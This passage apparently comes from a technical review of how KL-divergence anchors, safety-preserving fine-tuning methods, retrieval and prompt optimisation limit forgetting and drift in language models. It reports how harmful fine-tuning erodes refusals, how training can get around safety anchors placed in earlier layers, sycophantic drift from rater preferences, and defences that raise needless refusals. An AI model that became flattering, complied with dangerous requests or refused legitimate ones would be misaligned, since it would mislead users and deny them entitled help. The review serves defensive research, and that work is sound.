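| Compliance | 0.1% | 2.3% | 8.4% | 18% | 32% | 47% | 62% | 77% |

The seven steps sum to 0.35 nats, but the final model is 4.8 nats from the original on this request. The KL divergence between the first and last models, unlike the total variation, can be much larger than the sum over the steps between them. A developer who measures only the distance from the latest reference will never see a figure above 0.05 nats.

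Flattery can grow in the same way if most raters prefer it. Ten rounds with β at 1 amplify it as much as one round with β at 0.1.

Wang and colleagues give some evidence that losses accumulate in practice. They used Anchored Learning to train a model on mathematics, then medical calculations, then instruction following. Its score in mathematics fell from 93.6% after the first stage to 88.4% after the second and 70.0% after the third. Its score in medical calculations fell from 51.2% to 29.7% during the third stage. Anchored Learning still slowed the forgetting, since the model trained with a low learning rate lost more, ending at 33.0% in mathematics and 15.7% in medical calculations.

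### What would make a new reference "aligned"

The original reference is called aligned because it passed tests, and those results don't carry over to a copy of a later model. None of the experiments with ProRL, Anchored Learning or the online refiner measured safety. ProRL's validation tests covered mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and a graph-colouring puzzle.

Good task scores are no substitute for measuring safety. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), task accuracy kept rising with longer fine-tuning while safety got worse. When Llama 3.1 was fine-tuned on a harmful dataset, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 passes through the data. Safety declined less with mathematics and code data. The defences the researchers tested delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

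ProRL's rules for when to reset are also a poor fit for alignment. A spike in KL means the model is changing quickly, and the second version responds by making the changed model the new reference. That may be sensible for learning mathematics, but a developer worried about alignment has reason to stop and test the model before resetting the reference.

Re-testing the model before each replacement could catch the kind of drift in the compliance example early. If a developer sends the model 300 dangerous requests, a compliance rate of 2.3% would produce about seven failures on average, while the original's rate of 0.1% would usually produce none. The developer has to compare each new reference with the original, because if each may be one percentage point worse than the last, 15 replacements allow a decline of 15 points. Even a model that refuses all 300 requests could still comply with about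 1% of similar ones, and changes in behaviour the test doesn't cover could go unnoticed.

Keeping the original as a second anchor gives protection between tests. The aim is then to maximise

average reward − β₁ × KL(P ‖ latest reference) − β₂ × KL(P ‖ original).

Solving this as before shows that the odds of a response that earns 1 instead of 0 never rise by more than a factor of exp(1/β₂), however many resets there are. With β₂ at 1, the pharmacist's model levels off at answering 23% of the time, and β₁ affects only how quickly it gets there. The second anchor therefore limits total change again, but it also brings back the problems of a fixed anchor, unless the developer applies it only to behaviour that must not change.

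*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan, 2026) gives some evidence that the original model can remain a useful reference across several tasks. Ruellan fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on sequences of tasks that included code, German summaries and science questions. Training the models to match the original's logits largely prevented the loss of safety. The attack success rate averaged 5.4 percentage points lower than the original's, and needless refusals rose by 5.1 points. Training on example refusals and helpful answers reduced successful attacks on Mistral by 51.1 points but raised needless refusals by 53.4.

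Some flaws will get past both the tests and the second anchor, so a developer should keep every earlier reference and be able to return to it. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update because it still had the previous version. With a moving reference, a flaw may have entered several replacements ago, and going back that far also discards everything useful the model has learned since. The developer may also need to discard any user ratings of the flawed versions, or the next round of training could bring the flaw back.

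### A product that updates every few hours

At least one company already updates deployed models often enough to make this a practical problem. Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains its model on which suggestions users accept or reject. Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a new checkpoint and collect data for the next training step. The company reports that one model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

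Cursor uses a similar process for Composer, its coding agent, with a new checkpoint every five hours. Software in the editor turns users' interactions into a training signal for the next update. Cursor argues that real users are better for this than simulated ones because any model of a user introduces errors.

A checkpoint every five hours comes to about 34 a week. If a developer made each one the new reference, automated safety tests might fit between checkpoints, but careful human review would not. The developer could instead release updates frequently and replace the reference only when a checkpoint passes the full set of tests.

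## Anchoring only the behaviour that must be kept

A developer can also keep the original reference but anchor only part of the model's behaviour to it. For example, the refusal to explain bomb-making would stay anchored, while the answer to the pharmacist could change. This works only if the developer can separate the behaviour worth keeping from what has to change.

### Keeping correct answers and releasing mistakes

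The separation is easiest in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In August 2026, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposed correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), an anchor for such tasks.

It starts by splitting forward KL into three parts. Let q be the reference's probability of a correct answer and p the new model's. Write R⁺ and P⁺ for the way the two models divide their probability among correct answers, rescaled to sum to 1, and R⁻ and P⁻ for the way they divide it among incorrect ones. Then

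KL(R ‖ P) = [ q × ln(q/p) + (1−q) × ln( (1−q)/(1−p) ) ] + q × KL(R⁺ ‖ P⁺) + (1−q) × KL(R⁻ ‖ P⁻).

The part in brackets penalises changes in how often the model is right. The middle part penalises changes in its mix of correct answers, and the last part penalises changes in its mix of mistakes.

Take a reference that is less cautious with the pharmacist than the earlier one, and a marking program that counts a refusal as incorrect:

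| Response | Reference | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dose with a warning | 30% | 60% |
| Correct dose alone | 10% | 20% |
| Refusal | 45% | 5% |
| Wrong dose | 15% | 15% |

The new model is right twice as often and gets the dose wrong no more often than before, yet it is 0.71 nats from the reference. The change in accuracy accounts for 0.38 nats and the change in the mix of incorrect responses for 0.33. The mix of correct answers adds nothing because it is still three with a warning to one without.

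CoKL keeps only KL(R⁺ ‖ P⁺), so this improvement incurs no penalty. If the new model had given the dose with a warning 76% of the time and the dose alone 4% of the time, the CoKL penalty would have been 0.23 nats. CoKL keeps this term because a reward of 1 for any correct answer does nothing to preserve different ways of being right, so RL training can collapse onto one of them. In a small simulation with 12 correct actions out of 200, CoKL preserved more of the correct actions than other penalties did at about the same accuracy.

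When the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts, the ideal CoKL policy is always correct, whatever the value of β. The earlier formulas showed that the ideal policy under full KL is sometimes wrong.

But CoKL treats all incorrect responses alike, even though the mix of mistakes can matter more to a pharmacist than the mix of correct answers. Suppose the new model kept the reference's correct answers unchanged, but refused 5% of the time and gave a wrong dose 55% of the time. Full forward KL would be 0.79 nats, but the CoKL penalty would be zero. The reward would not change, because a refusal and a wrong dose both score 0.

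### Mathematics first, then conversation

The researchers tested CoKL in the experiment mentioned earlier, where they trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general conversation. Between the two stages, each model wrote eight answers to each of 512 mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded the problems it never solved. During the conversation stage, CoKL raised the probability of the saved correct answers and lowered the probability of the new model's correct answers to the same problems. These two effects cancel out when the new model's mix of correct answers matches the reference's.

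The table gives accuracy on three mathematics tests and a reward model's score for conversation, which has no fixed scale. "Correct answers only" means ordinary training on the saved correct answers, without the second push.

| Method | 0.6B maths | 0.6B chat | 1.7B maths | 1.7B chat | 4B maths | 4B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat stage | 45.9% | −12.9 | 58.6% | −8.9 | 69.8% | −5.1 |
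| No anchor | 4.1% | 74.0 | 35.0% | 37.5 | 56.0% | 49.1 |
| Full reverse KL | 34.4% | 61.1 | 41.2% | 38.3 | 23.6% | 37.3 |
| Full forward KL | 35.8% | 67.6 | 52.1% | 36.6 | 62.3% | 50.0 |
| Correct answers only | 36.8% | 69.3 | 52.2% | 36.7 | 62.2% | 51.1 |
| CoKL | 36.4% | 74.4 | 52.5% | 38.1 | 62.2% | 51.3 |

At the two larger sizes, full forward KL, which anchors the full policy, kept mathematics scores 17 and 6 points above those of the unanchored models and chat scores within a point of theirs. CoKL scored less than two points higher than full forward KL in chat and barely higher in mathematics, so repeated runs might narrow or reverse the difference.

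CoKL had a clear advantage only on the smallest model, where it scored 74.4 in chat against 67.6 for full forward KL. Training on correct answers only, which also ignores the mistakes, added 1.8 points. Most of the gain, another 5.1 points, came from CoKL's second push, which stops the penalty from rewarding higher accuracy on the mathematics problems.

This is perhaps less surprising than it would seem from the theory. The theoretical objection to full KL is that it pulls accuracy back towards the reference's on a task the developer wants to improve. In this experiment the penalty applied only to mathematics problems and the reward only to conversation, so the anchor was meant to pull mathematical accuracy back to the reference's level.

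CoKL in its pure form would not penalise a fall in accuracy from 60% to 10%, provided the mix of correct answers stayed the same. In practice, when none of the new model's eight attempts at a problem is correct, the second push disappears and the update simply favours the saved answers. This happened in 16% of cases on the smallest model and 3% on the largest. The researchers also tried an explicit penalty for falling below the reference's accuracy, but it lowered chat scores at all three sizes and did not reliably help mathematics.

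With reverse KL, the 4B model scored far below the unanchored model in mathematics, which is odd. The researchers chose each β by testing on the 1.7B model, and those values may have suited the 4B model poorly.

### Anchors aimed at refusals

No program can check most of what people mean by safe behaviour, so methods that protect safety have to define it some other way. Most define it as refusing dangerous requests.

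Constrained SFT, which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the method that newer ones try to beat. It rests on the observation that harmful fine-tuning mainly changes the first few words of a response, where a model begins either to refuse or to comply. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, give its loss for the word at position t as

−(2/βₜ) × ln σ( βₜ × ln(P/R) ),

where P and R are the probabilities that the new model and the reference give to that word. The update starts at the same strength as in ordinary SFT and fades as P rises above R. Once the new model is ten times as likely as the reference to produce the word, the update has 2% of its ordinary strength if βₜ is 2, and 89% if βₜ is 0.1. A developer therefore sets βₜ high for the first few words and low for the rest. The same fading stops DPO from correcting a misranked pair, but here it is deliberate.

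In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) anchor particular tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of particular positions. They gave harmful prompts to an aligned model and its base model, and recorded which tokens the aligned model favoured more. Their method, PACT, takes the 50 tokens with the largest average difference and penalises changes in their probabilities, with more weight on those that differed most. The top ten include "cannot", "Such" and "assistant", but also "or" and the comma.

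To test whether the tokens matter, the researchers made all 50 more likely in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, compared with 35.0% when they did the same with random tokens. Blocking the 50 tokens raised the share only to 41.5%. These tokens are apparently enough to produce a refusal, but the model could usually avoid harmful answers without them.

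PACT also changes the reference. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the frozen model predicts each word after reading the harmful words before it, which makes it less likely to refuse. PACT therefore runs the frozen model a second time without the user's prompt and mixes the two predictions. For the early words, the prompt-free prediction gets a weight between 27% and 73%. The weight is 50% when the new model and the prompt-free frozen model are equally uncertain about the safety tokens, and higher when the new model is more uncertain. On harmless data the two are usually similarly uncertain, so about half of the early reference comes from a prediction made without the user's prompt.

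Safety Bottleneck Regularization, the *Safety Anchor* method described in the first section, anchors the model's last internal state on a few separate dangerous requests. Because Lu and colleagues record that state at the end of each request, the anchor directly fixes only the first word of the response. A model could in principle begin with the usual word and then comply with the request.

Goel and colleagues take a different approach and vary the anchor strength during training. A safety critic gives the training data a risk score s between 0 and 1. The critic can be a language model that judges the responses, or a simple classifier that reads the frozen model's activations before it writes anything. The loss is then

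(1 − β) × SFT loss + β × KL, with β = 0.1 + 0.8 × s.

The paper defines the penalty as reverse KL but describes computing forward KL. With forward KL, the ideal result is a weighted average of the training example and the reference. If the critic detects no risk, the ideal model follows the example 90% of the time and the reference 10%. If the critic predicts harm with certainty, these proportions reverse.

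### Safety scores and task scores

In all the experiments in the next table, roughly one training example in ten was harmful and the rest were ordinary. The first two blocks cover sorting news articles by topic, and the third covers general instructions, with results averaged over five small models. Lu and colleagues list Constrained SFT as DeepAlign.

| Experiment | Method | Harmful responses | Task score |
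|---|---|---|---|
| News, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary SFT | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| | Constrained SFT | 45.5% | 89.3% |
| | PACT | 13.5% | 89.1% |
| News, Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary SFT | 69.7% | 91.0% |
| | Constrained SFT | 30.1% | 89.4% |
| | Safety Bottleneck Regularization | 5.1% | 90.1% |
| Instructions, five models | Ordinary SFT | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| | Constrained SFT | 7.9% | 66.6% |
| | Adaptive strength | 3.9% | 67.4% |

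Narrow anchors clearly can prevent most of the damage from harmful examples while lowering the task score by only one to three points. The three newer methods can't be reliably ranked by these numbers, because each group used its own data, tests and judge. Results for constrained SFT range from 8% to 46% depending on who ran it, and each newer method beat it in a paper by that method's own inventors.

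The loss in task accuracy can be much larger than in the table. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics with the same share of harmful data, ordinary SFT raised accuracy from 56.6% to 81.7%. With constrained SFT, accuracy was 56.0%, and 80% of the attacks still succeeded. With PACT, accuracy reached 80.9%, but 29.5% of the attacks succeeded.

In their experiments on news topics, most of the protection came from improving the reference rather than from narrowing the anchor. With a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary, 73% of attacks succeeded. Restricting the penalty to the 50 safety tokens reduced the success rate to 69%, and weighting those tokens by importance reduced it to 51.5%. Mixing in the prompt-free reference then reduced it to 10.5%. Narrowing the penalty did not improve the task score, which was 89.3% with the full penalty and between 88.5% and 89.2% afterwards.

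With no harmful data, PACT lowered successful attacks from 8% to 6%, but it also lowered task accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%. A developer with clean data might reasonably decide that the reduction in attacks wasn't worth the lost accuracy.

In a test on film reviews, Safety Bottleneck Regularization cut harmful responses from 68% to about 6% with a single anchored request. Anchoring eight requests, the default, added about 7% to the training time. The method's average score over four tasks was 78.2%, within a tenth of a point of the score for ordinary SFT.

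The main result for adaptive strength comes from harsher training, on only 300 harmful examples. Across five models and five safety tests, the average harm score (the share of responses judged harmful) was 0.629 after ordinary SFT, 0.089 with Constrained SFT and 0.065 with adaptive strength. This is weak evidence that adapting helps, because a good critic will flag every example in such a dataset and keep the anchor strong throughout. Goel and colleagues also tried a fixed β of 0.9 on the same kind of data and got nearly the same results as with adaptive strength on one benchmark. With the fixed β, 9.3% of attacks on the smaller Qwen model and 6.7% on the smaller Llama model succeeded, compared with 9.1% and 6.7% for the adaptive version.

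Adapting the anchor's strength should help on mixed data, where a fixed strong anchor would also limit learning from the harmless examples. The table shows that the adaptive method did well on mixed data, but Goel and colleagues do not report results for a fixed strong anchor. Their claim that non-adaptive training causes the trade-off between safety and usefulness therefore goes beyond their evidence.

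A critic that looks for harmful content is also least useful when harmless data cause the damage. When Phi-3.5-mini was trained only on school mathematics, 29% of attacks succeeded after ordinary SFT and 19% after SFT with adaptive strength, compared with about 1% before training. The accuracy figures from these runs are hard to interpret as learning because four of the five models got worse at mathematics, whichever method the researchers used. An anchor may therefore have helped partly by limiting bad training.

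### Whether safety has a separate place in the model

Many defences assume that safety occupies particular weights or directions inside a network, and that training can avoid them. The cleanest version is a null-space constraint. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. If the columns of a matrix X are the inputs that reach the layer on a set of protected prompts, the constraint allows only updates ΔW for which ΔW × X = 0. Then (W + ΔW) × X = W × X, so the layer's output on those prompts stays exactly the same. If the constraint is applied to every layer and all other weights are frozen, the whole model's output on those prompts also stays the same.

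If a layer has two inputs and the protected prompts always produce the values (1, 0), training can change the weights on the second input freely without affecting the layer's output on those prompts. A new dangerous request that produces (1, 0.5) is not protected, because its output depends partly on the weights that changed. Protecting more prompts covers more cases but leaves fewer directions in which the weights can change freely. Every word of every protected prompt can add a column of input values, and 1,000 independent columns leave 3,096 free directions in a layer with 4,096 inputs.

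The constraint guarantees that some behaviour stays fixed on some prompts. It doesn't show that safety as a whole lies in those directions, and Lu and colleagues give good reasons to doubt it. They trained a model on harmful examples while keeping its weights close to the aligned model's. The distance stayed at about 0.9, less than half of what harmless training normally produces, but the share of harmful responses still rose from 8% after 60 steps to 73% after 600. When they instead limited changes in the model's internal representations, the share rose from 12% to 59% while the measured change stayed almost constant.

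They then restricted each layer's update to respond to a single random direction in its input. Training restored harmful behaviour in every trial. If only a few directions could undo safety, random ones should nearly always have failed. The result is strong evidence against defences that look for the harmful directions and block them, but weaker evidence against a null-space constraint, because an update that responds to a random direction will almost never satisfy ΔW × X = 0 for the protected prompts.

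The position of the anchor within the network matters for the same reason. After training, 76.8% of responses were harmful with the anchor on the second of 32 layers, and 55.9% were harmful with it on the thirtieth. The share dropped to 5.8% only when the anchor was on the last layer. Any layers after the anchor could learn to turn a protected state into a harmful answer.

These were deliberate attacks, with training data that rewarded the model for complying. A developer who trains on mathematics is not trying to get around the anchor, but harmless data can also erode safe behaviour, so the many ways around the anchor are a concern even without an attacker.

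Goel and colleagues found that a simple classifier could usually tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using a model's activations, even in early layers. This doesn't prove that safety is separable, because training may be unable to change everything else without also changing the property the classifier detects, and the model may not act on that property.

The evidence for separation is better at the level of prompts. Lu and colleagues measured the distance between the final internal state for one anchored request and the states for various other requests. The mean squared distance was about 2.5 for unseen harmful requests and 6.8 for harmless ones. This helps explain how one anchor can protect against many harmful requests without affecting film reviews or arithmetic.

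The difficult requests fall between the clearly harmless and the clearly dangerous. A question about the largest safe dose of a painkiller shares much of its wording with a question about a fatal one. The main tests of Safety Bottleneck Regularization covered film reviews, news, mathematics and general instructions, so we don't know whether its anchor would preserve the pharmacist's refusal along with refusals of dangerous requests. Ruellan's experiments give some reason to worry, because training on example refusals and helpful answers made needless refusals far more common. PACT has a similar problem with words and punctuation, because "I", "can" and commas appear in ordinary answers as well as refusals.

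A developer can test this by writing pairs of requests that look alike but should get different answers, and checking both after training. If the model starts refusing the legitimate requests, the anchor is too broad, however well the model scores on dangerous requests.

### Behaviour without a verifier or a refusal

CoKL needs a way to check whether an answer is correct. For tasks that produce a continuous score, the CoKL paper suggests using a threshold to separate good responses from bad. For honesty or good judgement, that score would have to come from people or from a model trained on their choices. If raters enjoy flattery, flattering answers pass the threshold, and CoKL then preserves the reference model's mix of them. It does not protect honest answers that score below the threshold.

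The safety methods avoid this by focusing on refusals, which are fairly easy to recognise, but they protect only a small part of what alignment usually means. For example, anchoring 50 refusal words, or the model's state on a question about bombs, would probably not have prevented the sycophancy in OpenAI's update, because flattering a user about a business plan involves neither. A critic that looks for harmful requests would probably not have strengthened the anchor either.

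Emergent misalignment is a harder case because it appears in answers to general questions that nobody would think to list as dangerous. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues also found that different kinds of bad behaviour can vary separately, so a good refusal score is weak evidence about the others.

A developer could build narrow anchors for some of these. To protect honest criticism, it could collect weak business plans that the reference criticises frankly and penalise the new model for departing from the reference's answers. The developer would first need to know that flattery was a risk and have a reference that avoids it.

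A weak penalty on all the training data, alongside a strong one on the listed behaviour, could help limit changes nobody has listed. The adaptive method comes close to this because its β never falls below 0.1. Goel and colleagues measured only responses to harmful requests and task performance, so we don't know whether that weak penalty preserves honesty or anything else.

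## Retrieval and context instead of weight updates: what they can teach

All the methods so far change the weights and try to limit the damage. A developer can also freeze the weights and put the new material in the prompt. If x is the user's question and c is the added text, the frozen model gives an answer y with probability R(y|c, x) instead of R(y|x).

In the example of the company with a new chief executive, suppose the frozen model names her one time in a million when it sees only the question, and 99% of the time when the prompt includes the announcement. The reverse KL between the two sets of answers is about 13.6 nats. As calculated earlier, a model trained with anchored RL at β = 0.1 would name her only 2% of the time. The frozen model remains identical to its aligned reference even with the announcement in the prompt, because both give the same answers to the same prompt.

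The added text can come from several places, and what it teaches depends on where it comes from.

| Method | Text added to the prompt | Who writes it | What it mainly supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Passages from a document store | The documents' authors | Facts |
| Prompt optimisation | Instructions revised after mistakes | A language model | Ways of working, and facts about the task |
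| Written memory | Notes on earlier attempts | A language model | Both, in proportions that depend on the task |

### How retrieval supplies facts

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Software splits the documents into passages, and a second network, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it in the same way. The software then finds the passages whose numbers most closely match the question's and places them before the question in the prompt. To teach the system about the new chief executive, the developer only has to add the announcement to the stored documents.

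They compared retrieval with further training on the same articles, using 910 multiple-choice questions about American events from late 2023, after the models' training data ended. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, made a similar comparison with over 10,000 questions about events in 2024, and added SFT on questions and answers. Both groups tested Mistral 7B:

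| What the model received | Correct on 2023 events | Correct on 2024 events |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Training on the articles | 50.4% | 32.0% |
| Training on ten paraphrases of each passage | 58.8% | Not tested |
| Training on questions and answers | Not tested | 81.3% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 65.4% |

Training on the articles taught the model very little in either experiment, though neither used an anchor. Putting facts into the weights is apparently hard even before a penalty makes it harder.

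The comparison between SFT and retrieval is uneven, so SFT's 81.3% doesn't on its own show that changing the weights works better. Yang and colleagues had two language models write questions from the same passages, then trained on one set and tested on the other, so the trained model had practised on the events in the test. It also had a new output layer that only chose among the four options, so it may have learned what correct options tend to look like. Yang and colleagues warn that SFT can mix up learning facts with learning a format. Training a model on questions about different events would have shown how much of the gain came from the format.

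Training on raw text may have had an unfair disadvantage in the same experiment. The researchers split the articles into chunks of 1,000 tokens but report cutting off training sequences at 300. If that limit applied to the articles, the model saw less than half of their text.

It isn't clear whether retrieval and training work well together. In the experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, all three models did worse with both than with retrieval alone. Llama 2's score fell from 58.5% to 32.6%, so training on the articles seems to have damaged its ability to read them. But *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) cites earlier work in which the two methods complemented each other.

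### When the right passage does not arrive

Retrieval makes the model depend on the search. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that if the software finds the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists other weaknesses: splitting documents scatters the evidence, a fixed number of passages may not cover everything the question needs, and models can overlook or misread the relevant part of a long prompt.

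These failures become more likely when an answer needs several passages. If the search finds each passage 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all the needed passages 81% of the time when there are two and 66% of the time when there are four. The experiments above probably understate the problem, because the researchers wrote every question from a single passage that was in the store. Yang and colleagues designed their questions to require several facts, but the facts for each question came from the same 200 tokens of text.

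The weights also still hold the old facts. If the search misses the announcement, the model may confidently name the previous chief executive, and the user will see no sign that anything went wrong. Even when the announcement is in the prompt, the model has to answer from it rather than from an association that may come from thousands of training documents. Neither comparison tests whether it would, because both used questions about events after the models' training, which usually had no old answer to override. A better test would use facts that had changed, and could leave the old announcement in the store beside the new one, as many companies do.

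### Drawing conclusions from a prompt

A fact is much more useful if the model can draw the obvious conclusions from it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on some information, separately put the same information in its prompt, and in each case asked about things the text implied but never stated.

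In one dataset about fictional celebrities, the model learns, for example, that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and then has to pick the film's director from four names. With the dataset in the prompt, it got nearly every question right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, which is much worse than guessing. The training data included other celebrities whose names came at the end of a sentence, and the fine-tuned model always chose one of those. The low score therefore reflects a bias introduced by training as well as a failure to infer the director from the fact it had learned.

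Other tests used nonsense words so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. From "femp are more dangerous than glon", it should conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp. Putting the facts in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning on them, though by a smaller margin. It worked much better on syllogisms, where the model is given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" and should conclude that all troff are yomp. The advantage was moderate on a larger set of facts about 110 invented categories. When the model knew only which larger group a category belonged to, the prompt hardly helped it work out the category's other properties.

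The advantage of prompts has practical limits. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model did much worse with the data in its prompt, perhaps because it had no prior sense of what the words meant. A company's internal codes and product names could cause the same problem. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on some tests with the data in the prompt than after fine-tuning. On the largest datasets, the researchers included only an eighth of the documents because more text interfered with the model's answers.

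The researchers put the dataset in a model's prompt, asked it to write rephrasings, reversals and conclusions, and added these to the training set. In most tests, fine-tuning on the larger set worked at least as well as putting the dataset in the prompt. Some of the weakness of fine-tuning thus comes from data that state each fact in only one way, which would also explain why paraphrases helped in the experiment on 2023 events. This method still changes the weights, however, so an anchor would penalise the result.

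### Instructions and notes that improve with use

Documents often leave out how to do a task well. Prompt optimisation tries to discover this by trial and error. Agrawal and colleagues introduced GEPA, a widely used method, in 2025. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) explains it step by step.

GEPA keeps a collection of prompts and picks one that does best on some problems. The model attempts a few tasks with it, and a second language model reads the attempts, identifies what went wrong and proposes an edit. GEPA tries the edited prompt on a fixed set of problems, adds it to the collection and discards any prompt that others beat on every problem. Ordinary RL learns only from the score of each attempt, whereas the second model can identify where the attempt failed.

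In one task, HoVer-hard, the model writes a search query to find the Wikipedia pages needed to check a claim. The original prompt only described the task. A later version told the model to use exact page titles, add labels such as "(film)" or "(band)", and combine common titles with a more distinctive name so that the search engine would find the right page. Much of this is facts about Wikipedia and the search engine. The rest is procedure, which the model could follow because it already knew how to write a query.

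A written memory collects such lessons over many tasks. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE), Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a generator to attempt the task, a reflector to extract lessons from the result, and a curator to turn them into short entries. Ordinary software then adds the entries to a document called a playbook and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has a count of how often it helped or misled the model.

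The researchers added entries one at a time because rewriting the whole memory can destroy it. In an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model rewrote its notes after every task. After 60 steps the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without notes. So a written memory can be lost suddenly too, although the developer can restore an old copy of the file.

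Zhang, Hu and colleagues report average gains over other methods of 10.6% on tasks where the model operates software and 8.6% on financial analysis. The same frozen model, DeepSeek-V3.1, played all three roles, so the lessons did not come from a stronger model. On the software tasks, it could also learn without correct answers to copy, because it received feedback on whether its code ran. Many other tasks, such as writing business advice, don't provide that feedback.

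### Where text alone levels off

According to the ACE paper, GEPA has beaten RL by as much as 10–20% while using up to 35 times fewer attempts. When Tiwari and colleagues ran RL for much longer, it overtook prompt optimisation by a wide margin. They tested Qwen3-8B on HoVer-hard and on CodeIO, where the model predicts the output of a computer program. An optimised prompt raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2% on CodeIO and from 2.6% to 10.1% on HoVer-hard. RL reached 41.4% and 19.7%, so the prompt achieved about two-fifths of RL's improvement on each task.

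The gap was bigger in mathematics, where almost all the improvement came from changing the weights. The optimised prompt contained sensible advice, such as checking small cases and the endpoints of intervals, but telling a model to check a proof doesn't make it good at proofs. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers started from a version of the model that followed instructions poorly.

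Lampinen and colleagues found a similar limit with "derivatoids", an invented procedure that transforms mathematical expressions by unfamiliar rules, such as turning 64 to the power x into x to the power 64. With only a few examples, the model did better when they were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Adding more examples to the prompt hardly helped, but fine-tuning on more examples kept improving the results. The researchers gave the model examples without stating the rules, so explaining the rules in the prompt might have worked better.

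That distinction matters for the altered arithmetic that the anchored model in an earlier section failed to learn. The rule, that plus and times swap meanings, fits in one sentence. Teaching through text works well when someone can state the missing piece and the model can already do the rest. It works poorly when the skill consists of many small judgements that training has to adjust, or when nobody can describe what an expert is doing.

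Text in the prompt also adds computation every time the model runs. If a developer sends 18,282 tokens of notes with each of a million requests, the model has to process about 18 billion extra tokens. Software can store and reuse some of that computation, but not all of it. A successor to ACE, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), produced contexts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. A system that handles several such tasks has to choose which notes to load, so it can miss something it needs, as retrieval can.

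### Training the prompt and the weights together

Tiwari and colleagues combine the two kinds of learning in a method they call Fast-Slow Training (FST). The prompts are the "fast" part because they can change after a few attempts, and the weights are the "slow" part. FST still updates the weights, but it tests whether changes to the prompts can replace some of the learning that would otherwise happen there.

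Training runs in short cycles. GEPA first revises a set of four or eight prompts using the current model. The developer then makes six RL updates to the weights with those prompts held fixed. In each update, the model writes eight responses to every problem, divided equally among the prompts. The algorithm compares all eight, so the updates can reflect which prompts led to better responses. GEPA then revises the prompts to suit the changed model. The main runs have no KL penalty.

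The benefit of text is easiest to see on a task where RL alone would almost never sample the right behaviour. In one puzzle, the model must find a path through a network of points in which 25 branches leave the start and only one reaches the goal. Qwen3-4B solved none of 50 such puzzles in 16 attempts each. Ordinary RL earned almost no reward for about 250 updates. FST began to earn reward after about 50, because GEPA learned from the failures and wrote prompts that produced the first few successes.

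The table shows results on the main tasks. The fitted ceilings are estimates of where each run's scores would level off, based on curves the researchers fitted to those scores.

| | CodeIO | HoVer-hard | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, measured | 30.2% | 10.1% | Not given |
| RL only, measured | 41.4% | 19.7% | Not given |
| FST, measured | 43.7% | 22.9% | Not given |
| RL only, fitted ceiling | 43.0% | 17.3% | 46.4% |
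| FST, fitted ceiling | 47.4% | 25.0% | 49.2% |

FST also matched RL's best score with a third as many updates on CodeIO and HoVer-hard. In mathematics, RL took 1.4 times as many updates as FST to reach that score. Each FST update took longer than an RL update, about twice as long on CodeIO.

The measured scores are more reliable than the fitted ceilings. On HoVer-hard, the fitted ceiling for RL is 17.3%, but RL's best checkpoint scored 19.7% in another comparison by the same researchers, so 17.3% is not a true ceiling. FST's measured advantage is two or three percentage points, about half of the fitted gap or less. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the best measured scores on HoVer-hard were 22.3% for FST and 21.0% for RL.

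FST also has help that plain RL lacks, because a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, reads the failures and writes the prompts. This can't explain the whole advantage. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 optimise a prompt once and then kept it fixed during RL, the results were about the same as with RL alone, even when they put as much optimisation into that prompt as FST does in a full run. Revising the prompts as the model changes seems to matter. But when the model reflected on its own attempts during RL, without an outside model, it did worse than plain RL on both tasks.

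### How far the weights moved

Models trained with FST had up to 70% less KL divergence from the base model than models trained by RL to the same score. The *RL's Razor* experiments give some reason to expect that a smaller distance means less forgetting. FST is therefore attractive to a developer who would otherwise use a KL penalty, because the model stays closer to the base model without a penalty constraining it.

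The figure does not hold in mathematics, where the two methods had moved about equally far at any given score. Tiwari and colleagues again blame the starting model's poor instruction-following, but they did not test another model.

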